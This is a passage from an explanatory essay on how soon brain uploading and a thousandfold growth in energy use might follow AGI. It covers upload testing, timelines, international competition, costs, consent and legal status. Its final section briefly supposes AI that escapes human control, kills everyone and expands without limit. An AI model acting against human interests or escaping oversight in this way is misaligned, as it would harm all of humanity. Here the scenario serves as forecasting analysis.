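Even so, computing probably wouldn't delay an upload by many years if a moderate level of detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues think a cluster like xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, could be about large enough if communication between chips doesn't slow it too much. An emulation that needs hundreds of compartments per neuron would require far more computing power.

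### Checking an upload after the original is gone

Once a scan has destroyed the brain, nobody can question the original person, so most of the evidence for checking an upload has to be collected beforehand. Someone preparing for a scan could answer thousands of questions, perform tasks that measure reaction times and habits, and have their brain activity recorded. An independent group could keep some of the results secret from the upload's builders, because a model adjusted to fit all of them could pass the test by imitation, like the language model trained on a diary.

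The upload shouldn't have to match the person's answers perfectly, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested allowing differences no larger than the brain's own variation between repeated trials. If someone gave the same answers to 90% of questions when asked again a month later, an upload that matched 88% of their answers would be almost as consistent as the person was, while one that matched 60% would be far less consistent.

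Builders should also check the upload's internal activity, because the worm-controlled fly showed that a completely wrong mechanism can produce the right behavior. Before the scan, doctors could stimulate parts of the person's brain with magnetic pulses and record the effects. Simulating the same pulses in the upload should produce similar effects.

The body complicates these tests. People can lose limbs or their sight without losing their memories, so a simple virtual body may be enough to test memory. Skills such as playing the violin depend more on a particular body, and on changes in the spinal cord that a brain scan would miss. A map of the fly nervous system and its links to the body suggests that many local circuits share control of behavior, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

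The most convincing evidence would probably come from animals, because researchers could repeat the whole process. If uploads of 100 mice reliably kept each mouse's learned habits, researchers would have good reason to trust the method on a person, even though nobody could fully check that person's upload.

### A few years or several decades

Uploading could come within a few years of AGI if the brain's behavior depends mostly on things a scan can show. The fly model's 91% success with only one fitted number suggests that many details may average out. A synapse's size predicts its strength, and rules learned for one type of neuron might apply to billions of others. AI could run thousands of short animal experiments at once. Suppose researchers learn the rules from small animals in one year and confirm them in mice in another, while engineers perfect the scanning. Preparing and imaging a human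 brain takes four months in the earlier fast case, and fitting and testing the model might take another year. The first upload would then arrive about three years and four months after AGI.

The best reason to expect a much longer wait is that researchers have had a wiring map of the worm's 300 neurons for four decades and still have not produced a complete emulation. This is partly because they have lacked people and tools. The field of brain emulation is still tiny, and researchers have been able to control worm neurons with light only since 2005. AGI would solve the shortage of people, but it might still need many rounds of experiments to find out which molecules matter. A round that involves training mice, letting their memories age, scanning them and testing a model could take two years. At that pace, ten rounds that each depended on the last would take 20 years.

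Reading a memory from a preserved brain would be a good test of which view is closer to the truth. Researchers can already reactivate a memory in a living mouse by stimulating the cells that took part in a frightening experience, which produces activity much like natural recall. But they have to mark those cells while the mouse is alive, so this doesn't show that a static map contains enough information to identify the memory. None of the animal models in the table involves reading a memory from a map either.

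Fruit flies would be a sensible place to start. When a fly learns that a smell predicts punishment, dopamine weakens certain synapses between its memory cells and output neurons. Researchers could train 20 flies to avoid one of two smells, choosing each fly's smell by coin toss. They would then scan the flies and give the maps to a team that didn't know the results. The team would use rules it had fixed in advance to build a model of each fly and predict which smell the fly avoided. Guessing would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts.

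The labor needed for the experiment looks manageable. Liu's model of this circuit has about 6,300 neurons. People needed 28 minutes per neuron to correct the first fly brain map. At that rate, correcting 20 such circuits would take about 30 person-years, and AI could do much of that work.

If the team succeeded with ordinary electron microscope images, uploading within a few years would look much more plausible. If the team also needed protein labels, the result would still be encouraging, but human scans would need more rounds of imaging. If the team failed even with detailed labels, decades would seem more likely, because nobody would know what else to measure. Mice would be a harder and more informative test, since the team would have to predict how each animal's months-old memories affect its behavior in situations new to it.

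## Whether the technologies would be wanted and allowed

Even once uploading and large-scale energy harvesting are technically possible, people could reject them or have no use for them. A first upload would need the agreement of only one volunteer, one funder and one country, whereas a thousandfold increase in energy use would take up land and minerals on several continents, giving governments and residents many chances to stop it.

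### Competition between countries

Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but could not prevent one. If one US state banned the robots, builders would move to another state, which would collect the profits. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. He expects that someone would eventually allow them.

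The threat behind this argument is military. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output, and a small country full of robots could make more weapons than a populous one without them. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in industrial growth, in which case a country could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says such growth might concentrate in places like China and the Gulf states, because they have strong industry and permissive regulation.

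Competition takes time to work, though. Suppose a country with a tenth of the world's industry and electricity allows full automation while everyone else refuses. If its output doubled every year from the start, it would match the whole world's present output in a little over three years. But with the slow start in Binder's own model, the country would have only about a quarter of the world's present electricity supply after five years. Its rivals would be worried, but they would still be ahead and could decide to allow full automation too. Binder's argument is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last for decades, but a much weaker reason to expect a thousandfold increase within five years of AGI.

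### An agreement to slow down

*Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal to solve the holdout problem with a deal between the United States and China. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them all to data centers that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. The two countries would then raise a shared limit on AI abilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant people until they were confident enough in AI's safety to go further, perhaps around 2040.

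A robot economy also needs chips, so the same controls could keep chips from a country that refused to join. Binder's holdout would then have to build its own chip industry first.

The deal would not stop industrial growth, however. The plan's designers expect AI to raise annual economic growth to double- and even triple-digit percentages. At 100% a year, an economy grows about a thousandfold in a decade. Energy use might grow more slowly than output, but even on this supposedly cautious path it could increase nearly a thousandfold during the 2030s and 2040s.

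The deal could also collapse if the countries' economies grew at different speeds. If the US economy grew 150% a year and China's grew 100%, the US economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. The plan would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all sides monitor. Forethought raises a similar problem in space, where whoever moves first gets scarce orbital slots and more chances to improve its machines. It thinks this advantage could shape a bargain between the two countries even if no space race happens.

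Arms control has a mixed record. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. *Introducing Plan A* also warns that a country could use its hidden chips to develop a dangerous military AI, although the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Industrial growth would be much harder to hide. A solar field the size of a province would be visible by satellite, so rivals would notice when the cheater's industry was only about one doubling ahead.

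### How permission works now

The world's data centers use only about 0.3% of humanity's energy, but they have already become an election issue. Before the US midterms in November 2026, candidates campaigned on utility bills that they blamed on data centers, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Opposition to solar fields and robot factories would probably be local at first too, since the people living nearby would be affected most. Many people would live near a 1,000-terawatt system of Binder's film, which would cover 17% of the world's land. Nobody lives near satellites in orbit, and a single US agency licensed SpaceX's million data center satellites.

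National proposals mostly concern AI models rather than factories. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills in the US Congress, none of which is law. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another would let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Governments can act much faster when alarmed. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

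Limits on AI models could delay AGI without lengthening the wait between AGI and a thousandfold increase in energy use. They might even shorten that wait, because robots and solar panels would keep improving in the meantime. Rules about land, power lines and robots would lengthen the wait. According to the summary of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. That is plausible for rules that make production more expensive, since data from American industry already include such costs. But Binder leaves permitting time out of his construction estimates, and a three-year delay for permits would take up most of a five-year forecast.

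Public opposition may also matter less after AGI. Governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks full automation could free them from both needs, as oil wealth already does for some rulers. Such a government could cover farmland with solar film even if the farmers objected.

### Living well instead of expanding

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. A thousandfold increase would take about ten. People who mainly want comfort would have little reason to pay for the other six or seven doublings, so most of the demand for them would have to come from military rivalry, computing or products that nobody sells yet.

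Higher consumption would hardly delay the start of the expansion. With half-year construction delays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that electricity output would first double in 4.1 years with no limit on reinvestment, and in 5.3 years if people reinvested only 30% of output. The gap would widen with the second doubling, which would take another 1.9 years with no limit and 3.2 years at 30%. If every later doubling also took 3.2 years, a thousandfold increase would take about 34 years.

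Nobody knows how much people would reinvest. Binder does not trust any particular model of saving for an economy like this. He expects a military race to raise saving, and attractive new products or fear of a catastrophe to lower it. Forethought accepts that people might choose not to automate all physical work, but expects huge incentives to automate it, including the chance to end hunger and disease.

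### Who would pay for an upload

Competition gives countries much less reason to upload people. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), Binder estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the 20,000 chips in his central estimate would cost $40,000 an hour.

For that price, the emulation would work at one to five times human speed. It could not go much faster because thousands of chips have to finish each step of the simulation and exchange results before any can start the next. An hour of human-equivalent work would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. The same 20,000 chips could run more than 1,000 copies of today's leading AI models.

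Engineers might shrink an emulation by training a smaller neural network to imitate it. Binder thinks such a network could reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behavior, but he is much less confident that it would capture how a person changes over months or years. Even an emulation that was cheap to run would have to compete with AI built specifically for the job, which would not include the parts of a brain that control digestion or balance.

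His main exception is a world that has halted AI development, where emulations would have time to mature without facing ever-better competitors. He gives this a 1% chance, multiplying a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety by a 10% chance that countries could sustain a halt if emulations were useful. Both 10% figures are guesses, but the exception also looks narrow because Binder thinks researchers would need something close to AGI to work out how neurons change over time. The halt would have to come late enough for AI to help build emulations, and people would still have to prefer the emulations to the AI that helped build them. The pause in Plan A would not create much demand for emulated workers, because it would leave billions of genius-level AIs available.

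Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder where Binder works, expects much larger effects. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he imagines emulated people who copy themselves hundreds of times to work on a problem, or run thousands or millions of times faster than biological people. Someone unsure about a career could have a copy try it for several years and report back. Emulated people could also live anywhere computers can run, which would make settling space easier. Karnofsky calls digital immortality "small potatoes" by comparison.

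If Binder is right about costs, immortality may be the main reason to want uploading. AI could supply the extra workers and inventors, but it could not keep a particular person alive. Demand for uploading would then come from people who accept an upload as survival, and it would be weaker if medicine could keep them healthy instead. Metaculus forecasters think radical life extension is far more likely than uploading within five years of AGI. Someone who expects another century of good health has little reason to volunteer for a scan that destroys their brain.

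Even weak demand would be enough to fund the first upload. Binder estimates that the equipment for an all-out effort would cost around $10 billion, which a government or a very rich person could pay. Running the upload for a year would cost about $350 million at present prices, so there would be few customers until computing became perhaps a thousand times cheaper.

Mass uploading would also need a great deal of energy. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so an upload running on 20,000 of them would use 14 megawatts. A million uploads would use 14 terawatts, or 70% of humanity's present energy use, and eight billion would use about 5,600 times that present total. Better chips could cut this enormously. Without them, uploading everyone would require harvesting energy in space first.

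### Emulations as a way to make AI safer

Some people want emulations for safety reasons rather than because of cost. An emulation of a trusted person would start out with human values. It might supervise AI systems, or engineers might gradually make it more intelligent until it became a superintelligence that people could trust. *Digital people could make AI safer* says that digital people probably won't arrive before powerful AI, but suggests that the neuroscience involved could be useful sooner, for instance by improving links between brains and computers.

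Binder doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers can inspect an AI model's internal states and test it at length, but nobody knows how a person would behave as software that could copy or alter itself. Drugs already alter personality, and making someone much more intelligent would be a bigger change than any drug produces. Researchers who only want to study human values can ask living people.

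*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further, arguing that a team close to a complete emulation would already know how to copy parts of the brain's ability to learn. AI developers could use those parts to build more powerful AI long before anyone had a complete and trustworthy emulated person. Because emulation is so hard, research is most likely to stop at this dangerous intermediate stage.

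Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with most of this in the comments but defended mapping whole brains. He thinks small studies have already revealed most of what a large map would show about how the cortex learns. But he thinks a complete map could speed up research on the thousands of small groups of neurons behind innate drives such as loneliness and compassion, which might help people design AI with good motives. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, treats the same leakage into AI as a benefit, because developers might need ideas from the brain if making AI systems larger stopped improving them. AI has improved so quickly since then that this backup looks less necessary.

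This dispute matters a lot for AI safety, but even a campaign that stopped all emulation research today would barely change how long uploading would take after AGI. Binder estimates that all the emulation research done before AGI would shorten the later work by between two weeks and three months, depending on when AGI arrives.

### The first human subject

The first subject would most likely be a dying person in a country that permits assisted death, because the scan would kill the volunteer and in most countries nobody can legally consent to being killed. Waiting for a natural death would be legally simpler, but the team would have to be at the bedside to preserve the brain in time. Preserving the brain and scanning it decades later would allow time for the law to change.

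Consent is harder to get from the emulation. The volunteer can agree to the scan but can hardly agree on behalf of a copy that might wake up confused or in pain and want to stop. Small errors could cause this. Binder points out that sleep loss, common medicines and even a single genetic difference can affect how people think, feel or remember. He worries that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning would be "effectively drunk or insane".

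Engineers usually fix software by running it, finding the faults and starting again. If it took 1,000 trial versions to get an emulation right and each ran for a day, damaged minds would run for almost three years in total. Whether they could suffer is disputed. Karnofsky thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person would be conscious for the same reasons people are, a claim that *Digital people* questions. An ethics board could refuse permission simply because the emulations might be conscious.

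An upload would also have no clear legal status. Existing law would probably treat the original person as dead and pass their property to their heirs. The upload might not be able to own the computers it ran on, or sue anyone who switched it off. Karnofsky warns against a rule that would let whoever owns a server run anything on it, including copies of people. Owners could then experiment on those copies or force them to work. Strong rights for uploads would prevent this but would also slow development. If deleting a faulty version counted as killing someone, developers would have to store or support every faulty version they made.

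Caution could easily push a first upload past a five-year deadline. In the fast case described earlier, the first upload arrives after three years and four months. Binder suggests that a careful team might test the method on monkeys before trying it on a person. If those tests took a year and governments took another year to decide on consent and legal rights, the upload would arrive after five years and four months.

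### How control of AI affects each forecast

Energy use could grow fastest if people lose control of AI. Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century* points out that AI with goals incompatible with human survival could build its own technology and spread through the galaxy. Such an AI would have uses for energy whatever its goals were, and it would not need to leave land for farms or keep the climate comfortable. It might scan some brains to study them, but it would have little reason to let anyone live on as an upload.

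| Who controls AI | Energy use | Uploading |
|---|---|---|
| People, in a race between countries | Grows quickly after a slow start | Possible, but a low priority |
| People, with AI paused at human level and industry free to grow | Could still grow a thousandfold, over a decade or more | Possible, if governments allow human trials |
| People, with limits on both AI and industry | Grows slowly by choice | Waits for better evidence and new laws |
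| AI that acts against human interests | Could grow fastest of all | Probably nobody |

A race between countries could speed up energy growth, but it could also make people more likely to lose control of AI, since countries in a hurry have less time to check whether their AI is safe. Faster AI research would also help uploading, but only if enough people survived with the freedom and money to upload.

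The risk of losing control of AI can therefore make one person's forecasts for energy and uploading differ. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone and, if it does, a 50% chance that energy use grows a thousandfold within five years. If it doesn't, they give a thousandfold increase and a first upload a 5% chance each. Their overall forecast is 14% for energy and 4% for uploading. If the question excludes human extinction, as the Metaculus series does when AGI is the cause, both forecasts become 5%.
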